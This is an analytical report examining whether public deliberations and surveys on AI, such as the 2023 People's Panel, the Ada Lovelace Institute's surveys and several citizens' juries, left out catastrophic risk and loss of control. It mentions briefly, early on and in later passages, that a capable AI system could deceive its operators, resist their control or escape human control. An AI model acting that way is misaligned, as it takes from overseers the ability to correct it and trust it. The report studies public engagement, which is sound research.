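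Gina Neff, who ran a centre for technology and democracy at Cambridge, was apparently in the audience for the safety session that the panel attended on Tuesday afternoon. Her *AI Safety Summit Diary* (Neff, 2023) describes a conversation between the Conservative MP Chloe Smith and Sir Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist. Shadbolt said that frontier models were not conscious and would not become so, and that "there is nothing at home in the circuits". The speakers also discussed how the risks of AI could spread across public services, and Shadbolt wanted schools to teach a new kind of digital civics.

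Shadbolt's remark about consciousness would reassure a lay listener, but most safety researchers' concerns don't depend on AI being conscious. A chess program beats people without feeling anything, and a much more capable system could likewise deceive its operators or resist their control without any inner life. A specialist in the room could have explained this quickly. Neff quotes only a few lines, so somebody may have done so. The Fringe published recordings of its sessions, so a critic could check.

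The same part of the programme included a conversation with Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former deputy prime minister. Just before the summit, Clegg told an event in London that fears about AI resembled earlier "moral panics" over video games, radio and the bicycle. *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (Hogg, 2023) reports these remarks without naming the event, but it may well have been this conversation. Clegg also complained of a "Dutch auction" in which critics tried to outdo each other with outlandish theories of AI going wrong. The previous July he had said the chatbots of the day were "quite stupid" and far from autonomous.

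If Clegg said anything similar at the Fringe, members heard a case against alarm from a representative of one of the world's largest technology companies. This complicates the charge, because Clegg had no connection with data justice or the AI ethics movement, and any tilt his appearance gave the week came from the industry.

Other sessions came closer to frontier safety. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) lists Tuesday discussions on defining AI safety, with a keynote by Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, and on evaluating AI. A panel on the meaning of "AI safety", which Smith singles out in her summary of the week, considered how to manage a broad range of risks, "not just the most extreme". That wording includes extreme risks but gives little reason to think they got much time. The AI Standards Hub arranged a session on technical standards that covered frontier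 AI safety among other topics. It began at 11.30 on Tuesday morning, while the People's Panel was discussing everyday technology.

The choice was clearer on Thursday. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023) lists the day's subjects as the future of work, law and bias, "AI safety cultures", and information and democracy. The panel went to the sessions on work and democracy. The work session had about ten speakers, including Gilbert, who also addressed the panel directly, and the director of her institute. The panel could easily have swapped one of these sessions for the one on safety cultures, but that term usually refers to the habits that prevent accidents in places like hospitals and airlines, so the discussion may not have covered loss of control. A symposium on AI and national security also took place that day. It might have suited the members who,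 a day later, asked for practical safeguards against AI as a weapon of mass destruction.

The Fringe's programme, then, did include frontier AI. *The first AI Fringe*, a preview by Faculty, an AI company that helped to found the event, predicted that frontier AI would be one of the main themes, with a wider range of voices than at the summit. But none of these titles indicates a session on why some researchers expect machines to escape human control.

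That hour was available on the same Tuesday afternoon, about 50 miles away. London Futurists' *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell* describes a public event that the Existential Risk Observatory and the AI company Conjecture had organised in a hall next to Bletchley Park. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote a well-known book on the problem of controlling AI, was to give a talk. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, would reply, and a panel discussion would follow. Connected by Data included the Observatory's talks in its round-up two weeks later, so it knew about them by then at least. Taking eleven people to Buckinghamshire during a crowded first day would have been inconvenient, and a panel set up to observe the Fringe had an obvious reason to stay there. Still, the event shows that people who could explain the case for worry were nearby and keen to talk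 to the public.

### Who paid and who advised

The Mozilla Foundation, Connected by Data itself and two University of Cambridge programmes funded the panel. The Cambridge programmes were the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public and the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery, which helps researchers use AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute paid for the independent evaluation, and from the start Hopkins Van Mil named the institute among the panel's supporters.

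An advisory group oversaw the project. Connected by Data identified three of the group's members at a meeting in March 2024: Octavia Reeve of the Ada Lovelace Institute, Richard Milne of the Kavli Centre and Lex Harrison of Milltown Partners, who is almost certainly the Alexander Harrison who spoke to the panel. None of the three came from an organisation devoted to AI safety.

Three of the seven speakers therefore worked for organisations that also funded or oversaw the panel, or paid for its evaluation. This doesn't make them bad speakers. Harrison was an obvious person to explain the Fringe, since his firm ran it, and Samson's institute knew a great deal about public attitudes to AI. But an advisory group is supposed to notice what the organisers have overlooked, and people are more likely to notice that a view is missing if they meet it at work. Even one adviser from a safety organisation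 would probably have asked who was going to explain loss of control.

The evaluation has a similar weakness in principle, since the institute that paid for it had also advised the panel and sent a speaker, but the evaluator seems to have worked freely. The evaluation includes two points that are awkward for the organisers and that a compliant evaluator could have left out: members had no time to study the summit readout, and the participant was surprised at how few concerns the recommendations expressed.

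The same circle of organisations also used the panel's conclusions. Connected by Data, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Milltown Partners were among the five editors of the AI Fringe's report. The chapter on civil society, which the Ada Lovelace Institute edited, draws on views from six organisations, including Connected by Data and Gilbert's institute. It objects that voluntary codes don't make companies put safety first "now or in the longer term", which many safety advocates would endorse. It also argues that the public, too, wants regulation, and cites surveys and the panel's recommendation for a system of governance with citizens at its heart. This is a fair use of the recommendation, but it means that organisations which advised and briefed the panel later cited it as evidence of what the public wants. That makes it more important that somebody outside the circle should have had a say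 in choosing the speakers.

### What the ratings show

The evaluator asked members whether the information they received had been fair and balanced. Ten of the eleven answered; eight agreed and two were neutral. The evaluator put the same question to fourteen stakeholders, who were involved with the panel but not members of it. Ten agreed, one disagreed and three did not know.

These good scores are evidence against the cruder versions of the charge. No member marked the week down, and at least one or two probably would have if a speaker had ridiculed members' fears or a facilitator had cut off questions about killer robots.

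But participants can only judge the balance between views they have heard. The residents discussing their reservoir might call the weekend fair if the farmer, the angler and the swimmer all had equal time, even if the county had left out an engineer whose warnings they had never heard of. The more completely a convenor excludes a view, the less likely participants are to notice that it is missing, so they could rate even a thoroughly one-sided programme as highly as a balanced one.

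The panel's members were slightly better placed, because they knew from their own early fears and the summit's closing plenary that some people worried about catastrophe. But they may not have known that there are detailed arguments for this worry. Somebody who has seen the Terminator films and then hears a professor explain that the machines aren't conscious could reasonably conclude that they have heard both sides.

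Stakeholders should be better judges of balance, because they know the field and can notice a gap. But any who thought uncontrollable AI was almost impossible wouldn't have counted its absence as a gap. The three who answered "don't know" may have been the most careful of the fourteen, since anyone who hadn't attended the whole week couldn't judge. The one who disagreed could have objected to too little industry involvement, too much of it, or something else.

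Two other checks would measure balance better. Before the event, an organiser could show the proposed list of speakers to a few people from each camp and ask who is missing. Afterwards, the evaluator could ask members to write down the best argument for worrying about loss of control and the best argument against, and have specialists from both sides judge whether the answers represent the arguments fairly. Ten people could write their answers in a quarter of an hour. If most of them could state only one of the arguments, their belief that the week was fair would be weak evidence of balance.

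### How good are the organisers' excuses?

The organisers had six weeks, and Hopkins Van Mil announced the panel on 11 October, only two weeks before the first video call. People short of time invite speakers they already know, which is probably why so many of the seven came from organisations involved in the project. This is a convincing explanation of the organisers' motive, and nothing in the record suggests that anybody deliberately excluded a safety researcher. But the short timetable is a less convincing reason to think they couldn't have included one. The University of Cambridge, home to two of the panel's funders, also has a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Stuart Russell may have been hard to book at two weeks' notice, but a doctoral student from the centre could have attended in London or joined by video.

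Connected by Data also had little control over who spoke at the Fringe, which is a fair answer to any complaint about Shadbolt or Clegg. But it did control the choice of sessions and of the seven people who came to speak to the panel itself. Since half the programme came from somebody else, the obvious place to correct any imbalance was the half that Connected by Data controlled.

Facilitators raised other perspectives during the discussions, which is good practice and may have helped. How much it helped members consider catastrophic risk depends on which perspectives the facilitators raised and how well they understood them. A professional facilitator can tell members that some scientists fear losing control of AI. But if a member asks how that would happen, the facilitator has to improvise or move on, and the view tends to sound weaker than it is because nobody in the room can defend it.

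Panel members asked for more voices from industry and more about climate change. The request for industry voices is hard to interpret, because an extra executive could have made the panel either more or less worried. Technology executives disagreed about catastrophe as much as anyone else that autumn. Sam Altman of OpenAI had signed a short warning about the dangers of AI in May, along with hundreds of experts, while Clegg was comparing such warnings to a scare about bicycles.

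Climate is a more revealing case because it was on the Fringe's programme. Smith gives the theme of the Wednesday, the panel's second day in London, as "AI, biology, people, culture and climate", yet members still felt they had heard too little about climate. A subject could evidently be part of the week's events and barely reach the eleven people there to review them. The sessions on AI safety elsewhere in the building are therefore a weak answer to the complaint that the panel lacked a speaker on catastrophe.

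## Did the Ada Lovelace Institute's work with the public leave catastrophe out?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which advised the People's Panel and paid for its evaluation, had been consulting the public about data and AI for several years before the panel met. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, set up the institute in 2018. According to the institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), its founding principle is that decisions about AI can't be legitimate without the views of the people AI affects most. That principle leads naturally to harms that fall on some people more than others, such as a benefits claimant whom a computer wrongly rejects or a young Black man whom a camera mistakes for a suspect. Extinction would affect everyone, so the principle doesn't point to any particular group to consult about it, and the institute's exercises could easily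 leave catastrophe out without anyone deciding to.

### Faces, fingerprints and pandemics

In 2020 the institute convened the Citizens' Biometrics Council, a public dialogue about technologies that identify people by their faces, fingerprints or other physical features. Members thought these technologies were "more ok" when they served public safety or health, but not when they infringed privacy and other rights. They wanted an independent body to oversee the field, with penalties in proportion to the offence, and made six recommendations on bias, discrimination and accuracy. The institute brought members back in November 2022 to comment on proposed guidance from the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator.

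The council's remit covered one family of technologies, so leaving out extinction is no more suspicious than leaving out driverless cars. The choice of witnesses hardly matters either, because even if every speaker had been terrified of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, they would have had little reason to raise it in a discussion of passport gates. Members probably came closest to a danger on that scale when they objected to uses that could enforce social control, since a government that can track everybody is harder to remove, although humans still run it.

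The institute hasn't avoided frightening subjects. It convened citizens' juries on the governance of data in pandemics and published their findings in 2022, when Covid-19 had killed millions of people. Jurors worried that the authorities might later use health data to watch or profile particular groups, and one juror wanted a "democratic parliament of technology". But the juries' remit was how data should be governed, with the pandemic only as background.

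Nobody would mistake these dialogues for the public's verdict on AI as a whole. The institute's two national surveys are easier to read that way, because both have the title *How do people feel about AI?*

### Seventeen uses of AI

The institute ran the surveys with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. For the first, *How do people feel about AI?*, 4,010 adults in Britain answered questions in November and December 2022. It covered 17 uses of AI, from unlocking a phone with one's face to simulating climate change. The researchers asked about specific uses because a question about AI in general gets a vague answer and because few people can explain what AI is. In an earlier government survey, only 13% said they could explain it fully.

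Survey respondents heard from no expert witnesses and read only a short definition of AI and a few sentences about each use. For cancer scans, they read that the technology learns patterns from past patients' scans and gives the doctor a prediction. Each person answered about nine of the 17 uses. One question was, "To what extent are you concerned about the use of this technology?" Respondents also ticked their particular concerns on a list the researchers had written for that use.

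A retired engineer might love her smart speaker, trust passport gates and believe that a laboratory will one day build a machine nobody can switch off. In the questions on smart speakers, "this technology" means her speaker, so she answers truthfully that it doesn't concern her much. She says the same about passport gates and cancer scans, and the researchers count her among the optimists. Her fear isn't about any of the 17 uses, so none of the questions about them gives her a reason to mention it. At the end she can ask for laws and regulations, but nobody will know why she wants them.

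The researchers looked beyond everyday products to include driverless cars, which concerned 72% of respondents, and robotic care assistants, which only a third had heard of. Their design can capture worry about a particular use of AI, but not about how capable AI might become.

One of the 17 uses, autonomous weapons, did involve killing people, and it concerned 71% of those asked. The most common specific concerns were that people would rely too heavily on the technology (54%), that it would be hard to know who was responsible for a mistake (53%) and that it would be unreliable (41%). Overreliance was also among the top concerns about using AI to assess loans. The concerns were similar partly because the researchers built all the lists around common themes such as accuracy, bias and accountability, which suit loan assessment better than weapons.

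The best defence of the omission is that fieldwork began two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people outside specialist circles were discussing extinction from AI. It would be unreasonable to blame researchers for not asking about a controversy most respondents hadn't yet heard of.

Questions about specific uses also give regulators findings they can act on. In this survey, 88% of people thought that AI for assessing cancer risk was beneficial, but 56% worried that doctors would rely on it instead of their own judgement. A health regulator could respond by requiring a doctor to check every result. General questions are much less helpful. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted that when the Office for National Statistics asked people whether AI would affect society positively or negatively, the most common answer was somewhere in the middle.

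### The second survey

The second survey was recent enough that its date cannot excuse leaving out catastrophic risk. The two institutes surveyed 3,513 people across the United Kingdom between 25 October and 24 November 2024, a year after the Bletchley summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*, which reports the results, presents the survey as part of Public Voices in AI, a publicly funded programme. The other partners were University College London, the company Elgon Social Research and the Digital Good Network, a research network at the University of Sheffield. None of the partners exists mainly to study catastrophic risk.

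To hear from people whom surveys tend to miss, the researchers recruited extra respondents with low incomes or few digital skills, and extra Black and Asian respondents. This revealed differences between groups that an ordinary sample would have hidden. For example, 57% of Black respondents were concerned about police use of facial recognition, compared with 39% of the public. Half of respondents said they did not feel represented in decisions about AI, and the institute warned of an "AI-cracy", in which a small, privileged group controls AI at everyone else's expense. Safety researchers mostly worry about losing control to machines rather than to other people.

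To let everyone answer every question, the researchers cut the number of AI uses to eight. They dropped autonomous weapons and ten other uses, and added mental health chatbots and general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT, the technology that had brought catastrophic risk into the news. 47% of the public were concerned about language models. The researchers listed eight specific concerns about them, and respondents could also write in another.

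| Concern about language models | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weaker problem-solving or critical thinking among users | 66% |
| Bias from the training data | 50% |
| Offensive or harmful content | 47% |
| Difficulty knowing who is responsible for a mistake | 46% |
| Infringement of copyright | 45% |
| Job cuts | 42% |
| Less secure personal data | 40% |
| Environmental harm from energy use | 26% |
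| Something else | 5% |

No option mentions people losing control of AI or using it to make weapons. An option about weapons would have fitted the survey's design, because it concerns what people could do with existing chatbots, and one of the Bletchley roundtables had raised the issue a year earlier. Some respondents who ticked "offensive or harmful content" may have been thinking of instructions for a nerve agent, but others will have been thinking of racist jokes.

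The 5% who chose "something else" amount to roughly 175 people. The institute's report doesn't print what they wrote, but the institute put the survey data online. Even if none of these people mentioned loss of control, that would prove little, because people who answer surveys tend to choose from the options they are given. Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott showed this in an American experiment published in *Science* in 1987. When asked to name the country's most important problem, only about 2% of people named one of four unusual issues, but 60% chose one of the four when the researchers listed them as options and said that any other answer was also welcome.

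The questions on regulation are more useful to somebody worried about catastrophe. The researchers asked how important it was for the government or regulators, and not just companies, to have powers over AI such as monitoring risks, setting safety standards and obtaining safety information from developers. Of the respondents, 88% thought the power to stop the use of a dangerous product was important. The institute describes this power in two ways, as stopping a product that "causes harm" and as stopping one that poses a risk of serious harm. The difference is fairly small for a biased hiring tool, but a power that starts only after the harm has happened would be close to useless for a system that might escape human control.

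In the same report, the institute pointed out that British law did not require anyone to test the underlying models regularly for safety risks, and it criticised the government for repeatedly delaying its consultation on AI legislation. Many people who fear extinction want such tests too. The institute used the survey to argue for powers that might help prevent a catastrophe, although the survey can't show whether the public fears one.

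These questions about powers gave legislators some of the clearest guidance in the survey, even though they didn't refer to any of the eight uses. The need for practical answers is therefore a good reason to ask about uses, but not to leave out more general dangers.

### A poll that asked about extinction

Public First, a British policy and polling firm, did ask about extinction. It polled about 2,000 adults online in August 2023 and another 2,000 in September. Dupont (2023), who wrote up the results for the firm, reports that 48% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, while 12% disagreed. The other 40% presumably took neither side or didn't know. The wording came from a short warning that Sam Altman and hundreds of experts signed that May.

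About 65% of respondents thought an AI much more intelligent than a human was possible, while only 17% thought a time machine was. In a separate poll, Public First asked people to suppose that AI at least as intelligent as a human arrived within a few decades, and 70% said it would be dangerous. When they explained why, they were far more likely to mention the dangers of greater intelligence than jobs or fairness. One wrote, "Just look at humans," and several cited the Terminator films.

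This is good evidence that many people take the danger seriously once somebody raises it, but weaker evidence that they often think about it. Dupont calls the explanations "unprompted", but the pollsters had just asked people to imagine a machine as clever as themselves, which is more likely to suggest a takeover than an unfair loan decision. People also tend to agree with statements they are given, and this one placed AI next to two widely accepted dangers. When Public First asked which three issues politicians should do more about, only 4% chose regulating new technologies such as AI, while 50% chose hospital waiting lists.

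The form of a question can greatly change the answer. When Public First asked people to select from a list every technology likely to arrive within 30 years, 43% selected a computer program as intelligent as a human. When it asked about that program directly, in another poll, 72% thought it was likely. Differences between the samples may explain part of the gap, but it is still a reason not to take either organisation's percentages at face value.

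Public First wasn't neutral either. Dupont argues in the same paper that superintelligent AI would by default be extremely dangerous, and recommends policies to deal with it. That is a reason to read Public First's questions carefully, just as the Ada Lovelace Institute's interest in fairness is a reason to be careful with its lists of concerns.

One of the firm's techniques would have improved the Ada–Turing surveys. The firm asked people to score each risk from 0 to 10 twice, once for how likely it was and once for how dangerous it would be if it happened. Deepfakes, meaning convincing fake images or video, scored highest for likelihood, and new biological weapons developed with AI scored highest for danger. Somebody who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely but still wants the government to guard against it can express both views with two scores, but not by ticking a box on a list of concerns.

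A poll can't test how well people's reasons stand up to argument. Many of those who saw little danger told Public First that humans could simply switch a troublesome AI off. Safety researchers have an answer to this, and their critics have a reply, but an online questionnaire is badly suited to presenting either. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself argues that complex or contested topics need careful and deep public engagement, and few topics in AI fit that description better than catastrophic risk.

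### What the institute told policymakers before the summit

The institute's October 2023 evidence review fits the charge of leaving out catastrophe better than anything else in its work with the public. The institute wrote it to help policymakers understand what people thought about AI, at the time of the Bletchley summit and afterwards. Its researchers drew on 14 surveys, nine deliberative exercises and a handful of smaller studies. They found that people welcomed AI in science and health, disliked it in decisions about welfare or jobs, distrusted private companies and wanted regulation with "teeth".

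The review doesn't discuss extinction or the possibility that humanity could lose control of AI. Its discussion of control is about people's control over their own data and over decisions that affect them. The institute concludes that governments should pay particular attention to how AI affects everyday life now.

The title *What do the public think about AI?* is broad enough to cover extreme risks, and the review's intended readers were about to hold a summit on the most capable systems. Part of the omission is excusable because Public First's paper came out on 13 October, probably too late for the institute's researchers to use.

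But the institute did use an older survey that had asked about extinction. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans about the long-run effect of machines that could do almost any paid work better than people. About 12% chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. The institute cites the survey twice, on people's mixed feelings about AI and on whom they trust to develop it, but doesn't give that result. A reviewer has to leave out most of each source, and 12% is a small minority. Still, a minister going to Bletchley would have had more reason to want that figure than any other.

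The gap also weakens the institute's suggestion that the evidence can show where policymakers' attention, "for example in national security", doesn't reflect the public's main concerns. The institute admits in the same passage that the studies had not necessarily asked about safety. If researchers mostly ask about welfare claims, smart speakers and facial recognition, the concerns they record will mostly be about those things.

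The institute acknowledged other gaps. It said that there was too little research outside the English-speaking West and among some minority groups, and that the public needed more involvement in decisions about foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. A sentence saying that few British studies had asked about extreme risks would have answered most of this criticism. Carelessness or habit explains its absence at least as well as intention does. The review also came from the same small circle as the People's Panel. Octavia Reeve, a panel adviser, helped to write the review, and Jack Stilgoe, a panel speaker, commented on a draft.

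### A wider meaning of safety

The review says that experts have no agreed definition of "safety", and argues that the word should have as broad a meaning for AI as it has for medicines, air travel and food. It does not dismiss catastrophic risk or ask the government to drop it from the summit. Aviation safety is largely about preventing rare disasters, so the comparison with air travel does not favour everyday harms over them.

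Dupont, who opposed the institute's position, read it in the same way. Dupont describes the institute as wanting an "expansive" definition that would cover the risks of current systems and of advanced or superintelligent ones. An opponent had good reason to point out any rejection of catastrophic risk, so the description is fairly good evidence that the institute asked to add subjects rather than replace them.

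Dupont wanted something narrower, a government AI safety institute that would deal only with advanced and superintelligent AI. Dupont argued that extreme caution makes sense for systems that might overpower humanity, but may be a mistake for today's systems, which are sometimes fairer than the human judgement they replace. Other organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, already dealt with present harms. In this exchange, the writer worried about extinction was the one who wanted to leave present harms out, although from the remit of a technical agency and not from a public dialogue.

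An organisation can sincerely support a broad definition of safety and still put nearly all its effort into one part of it. The Ada–Turing surveys lean that way, most clearly in the eight concerns about language models that they listed for respondents. The institute had argued that safety should cover more than ministers had in mind, so it would struggle to explain why it didn't need to ask the public about the part ministers were already discussing. A ninth concern, about people losing control of the technology, would have taken respondents a few seconds to read.

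## Do other ethics-led exercises show the same pattern?

Connected by Data and the Ada Lovelace Institute worked together on the People's Panel and share several contacts, so their exercises are close to a single piece of evidence about how ethics-led convenors behave. This section adds five exercises run by others, three from 2016 to 2019 and two that their organisers wrote up in 2026. These are too few to show how common any practice is, and not all the convenors are clearly part of the AI ethics field. But the 2026 accounts are fairly candid about how the organisers planned and ran the exercises.

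### Early dialogues and their time limits

A written instruction to participants to leave superintelligence or science fiction aside would easily prove that a convenor screened out catastrophic risk. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, came closest to giving one. In 2016 it held a public dialogue on machine learning, in which computers learn from data instead of following fixed instructions. *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017), by Ipsos MORI, the polling firm that ran the dialogue, gives the project's focus as "current and near-term (5-10 years) applications". The Royal Society repeated the five-to-ten-year limit in its own summary.

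These words limit the period, not the subject, but they still exclude most of what worries people about catastrophe. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers that same year, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 45 years. If that was roughly right, a discussion limited to ten years would leave out the machines that safety researchers fear, even if nobody dismissed those fears. The Royal Society had a respectable reason for the limit, since it wanted the dialogue to inform a policy project, and forecasts about technology get much worse after a decade.

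Participants at weekend events in Birmingham and London worked through examples from health, social care, marketing, transport, finance, crime, education and art. Their questions included whether a machine would decide on its own and how serious the consequences might be, which are also sensible first questions about loss of control. But Ipsos MORI reports that they found it hard to discuss regulation, especially safeguards for machines that make important decisions without people, partly because they had concentrated on which uses were acceptable. Spending an hour on more autonomous systems might have made that discussion easier.

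The dialogue also prompted four workshops on the stories people tell about AI. The Royal Society's account of them explores the limitations of common narratives, fictional and otherwise, and suggests how professionals "might move beyond them". The workshops began in May 2017, after the dialogue, so they can't have screened anything out of it. Many safety researchers are also tired of comparisons to the Terminator, so criticising such narratives doesn't necessarily mean dismissing catastrophic risk, though a safety advocate could read it that way.

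In Canada, the University of Montréal began consulting people in February 2018 on a declaration of principles for responsible AI. The Montréal Declaration's organisers report that more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders took part over three months, in 15 public spaces. Groups of five to eight discussed scenarios about education, health, smart cities, justice and work. The organisers set every scenario in 2025, which limited how far ahead people looked, much as the Royal Society's ten-year limit did. A scenario probably steers people more firmly than a time limit does, because everyone starts from the same story, and a story about a courtroom gives people little reason to bring up runaway AI.

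The declaration's working group included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as one of its organisers told Canadian parliamentarians in testimony on openparliament.ca. Bengio is now among the best-known scientists warning about loss of control, but he took up that cause publicly only in 2023, so he can't count as a safety voice in 2018. A critic who saw his name on the list today might be misled into thinking that the workshops had discussed extinction at length.

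The third early exercise had the narrowest subject. In *Engaging citizens in the ethical use of AI for automated decision-making*, the RSA, a British charity that promotes social reform, announces a citizens' jury on the use of AI to help make decisions. Jurors had to answer the question, "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use an automated decision system?" Typical systems predict whether a defendant will reoffend or how well a job applicant will perform, neither of which has much to do with extinction. But the words "if any" allowed jurors to answer that such systems are never appropriate, more freedom than some later convenors gave.

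The RSA also asked its recruiters for a mix of people with positive, neutral and negative attitudes to AI, whereas the People's Panel was chosen by lottery without regard to attitudes. The RSA's decision to seek out people who disliked AI suggests that it did not want a docile jury.

*Democratising Decisions About Technology* (Explore AI Ethics, 2019) names DeepMind, the AI company that Google owns, as the RSA's partner. The jury's subject was automated decisions, even though one of DeepMind's founders, Shane Legg, had said publicly in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. DeepMind's support for this jury is some evidence against the idea that the industry wanted the public to worry about runaway AI instead of present harms.

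The three exercises set limits on dates, sectors and types of system. None is known to have ruled out superintelligence or science fiction by name.

### Brussels: a question the organisers did keep out

A convenor in Brussels deliberately kept a subject from participants, but it wasn't catastrophic risk. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) describe a citizens' jury they helped organise on a hypothetical AI system that would decide which households get electricity during a brownout. Both researchers work at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and favour an AI ethics that starts from the experience of the people affected instead of from experts' principles.

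Online and street campaigns recruited 100 potential jurors, and a stratified lottery picked 20 of them. Fourteen came to the first of three eight-hour sessions, 12 to the second and nine to the last. They heard from a computer scientist and a legal scholar, took home a folder of reading, and ranked households and values. In the last session they wrote short stories, either utopian or dystopian, about a future in which the system exists. This was a better design than the People's Panel's postcard exercise, which covered only futures in which AI had gone well.

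The jury's remit gave nobody a reason to discuss extinction, but the jurors did deal with control on a small scale. Their seven principles included requirements that the system never cut off a household without checking the situation, that outsiders be able to audit it, and that it take users' objections into account.

Early in the planning, though, the researchers told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should do this job at all. They had adopted "guidance ethics", a method that excludes that question and focuses on how to bring a new technology into society. Pop Stefanija and Heyman write that they considered the question legitimate but had to narrow the focus because they were part of a collaborative project about AI. One juror complained in a questionnaire that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary".

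Pop Stefanija and Heyman have published what they told the facilitators and why, and critics of ethics-led convenors rarely have such good evidence of intention. Their motive was institutional, because a research team with a grant to study AI for sharing out energy can't easily let its jury decide in the first hour that nobody should build it. They weren't acting out of hostility to safety research. Many ethicists would want a jury to ask whether the AI should be built, and Pop Stefanija and Heyman criticise themselves at length for suppressing that question. When a subject is missing from a dialogue, it makes sense to look at who paid for the project and what they needed from it before blaming the organisers' opinions.

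Safety advocates have their own reason to dislike the instruction, because proposals to pause frontier AI raise the question of whether to build a technology at all. A convenor who used guidance ethics for a general panel on AI would rule out a pause before any participant had suggested it, even if the convenor had no opinion about extinction.

The juror's complaint also suggests that participants can notice when an obvious question is missing. People asked how a machine should ration electricity may wonder why a machine should do it, but a missing technical argument is much harder for a lay person to spot.

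The choice of speakers was less deliberate. Members of local energy-sharing schemes could have addressed the jury, but none did, partly for practical reasons and partly because of the researchers' assumptions about who counts as an expert. Such assumptions could also exclude safety researchers, without any record in the minutes.

### Edinburgh: a broad subject and a missing topic

The Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange is harder to defend, because its subject was broad and it took place long after governments had taken up catastrophic risk. On 26 March 2026, 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public spent a day discussing AI. The University of Edinburgh calls the event a stakeholder assembly. The organisers of a stakeholder assembly bring together people with relevant jobs or interests, such as a doctor or a council official, and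 ask them to draw on what they know, whereas the organisers of a mini-public choose members by lottery.

A minister therefore couldn't fairly cite the 99 participants as a sample of the public, however carefully they deliberated. But people who deal with AI at work are more likely than people chosen by lottery to have already heard the arguments about catastrophe. They depended less on the speakers for those arguments, so it is harder to blame the speakers alone for the subject's absence from the results.

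The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) lists 13 speakers across three sessions: infrastructure, adoption and applications, and ethics and governance. At least ten worked for the university. The speakers included engineers, health researchers and a professor of language processing, but none had a job title indicating that they specialised in AI safety. The ethics session focused on health data, children's safety online and the use of data in public decisions.

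After the talks, each of 13 tables received its own "provocation", an open-ended prompt, and wrote three policy actions on cards. Facilitators grouped the cards on a wall and marked duplicates to show where consensus was strongest. This is a sensible way to find common ground in a day, but it works against any concern that only one table raises. If a single table had asked for limits on the most powerful systems, its card would have had no duplicates and might easily have been dropped before the university drew up its 16 recommendations. Checking the cards would show whether this happened.

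The university presents the recommendations as its own, shaped by the discussions, and states that they aren't a verbatim record. Some would benefit the university. It asks the British government for long-term funding for the national supercomputer, which it hosts, and for a standing citizens' assembly on AI with the university "as its institutional partner". It also develops AI as well as studying AI ethics, so it is only loosely an ethics-led convenor. If its interests shaped the report, they are more likely to have affected the coverage of supercomputers than of extinction.

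In the foreword, Michael Rovatsos, a professor of AI, acknowledges that the report "does not cover every dimension of AI policy" and gives national security as an example of a subject that needs separate attention. He doesn't mention loss of control, and readers can't tell whether the organisers considered it part of national security or didn't consider it at all. Since he was writing after the event, his remark isn't evidence that anyone told participants to avoid either subject.

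Like the Brussels jury, the Exchange more or less took the use of AI for granted. The University of Edinburgh sums up the day's recurring theme as "not whether AI should be developed, but on whose terms". Participants may well have agreed, but two of the programme's three sessions were about building AI infrastructure and putting AI to use, which made that view easy to adopt.

There is also little sign of the distraction argument. Morgan Currie, who studies data and society and spoke in the ethics session, says in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* that people want more than "the narrow visions on offer by foreign-owned Big Tech". That complaint is about who controls the technology, and someone who feared extinction could also make it.

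### Who would set the question for the world?

The choice of question would matter even more in a worldwide dialogue. Connected by Data has used interviews and workshops from mid-2024 to consider how to organise one. *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* (Davies) presents the options, and *OpenGovHub discussion* (Davies) summarises five of them for an event in September 2024. These five differ considerably in who would choose the subject.

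- **Deliberative review.** Regional panels would feed public views into scientific reports or global summits, so the subject would largely follow the report or summit.
- **Global assembly.** A lottery would choose the members of an independent core assembly, and communities would organise their own alongside it. Somebody would still have to write the core assembly's question, but the communities could presumably add theirs.
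- **Distributed dialogue.** Local partners would all follow a common framework. Its authors could leave a subject out of every dialogue at once.
- **Collective intelligence.** People would take part through digital platforms. Some existing platforms let participants submit statements for others to vote on, which gives them more say over the subject than a fixed programme does.
- **Commissioning body.** A group of experts would have money to commission dialogues from existing assemblies, and would choose the topics.

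None of these descriptions mentions severe risks, whether to include or exclude them. Davies's only example of a topic is the environmental impact of AI, which a standing climate assembly could consider. He also writes of "the hype around AI and its risks" giving way to practical decisions and rules. He may mean that the risks are hype, or only that a noisy debate was settling down.

Deliberative review would give the public the most opportunity to discuss catastrophic risk. The Bletchley summit and the international scientific report that governments commissioned there both covered loss of control. A convenor who wanted to keep the subject from the public would be unlikely to propose attaching citizens' panels to such summits and reports. However, the People's Panel showed that attaching a panel to a summit isn't enough to ensure that the panel takes up catastrophic risk.

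### Looking for a counter-example

The table sets these exercises beside the British ones from 2020 onwards.

| Convenor | Year | Remit | Stated exclusions | Safety-field speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Society | 2016 | Machine learning | Focus on the next 5–10 years | Unclear |
| University of Montréal | 2018 | Principles for responsible AI, in five sectors | None known; scenarios set in 2025 | Unclear |
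| RSA | 2018–19 | When automated decisions are appropriate | None known | Unclear |
| Ada Lovelace Institute (Citizens' Biometrics Council) | 2020 | Biometric technologies | None known | Unclear |
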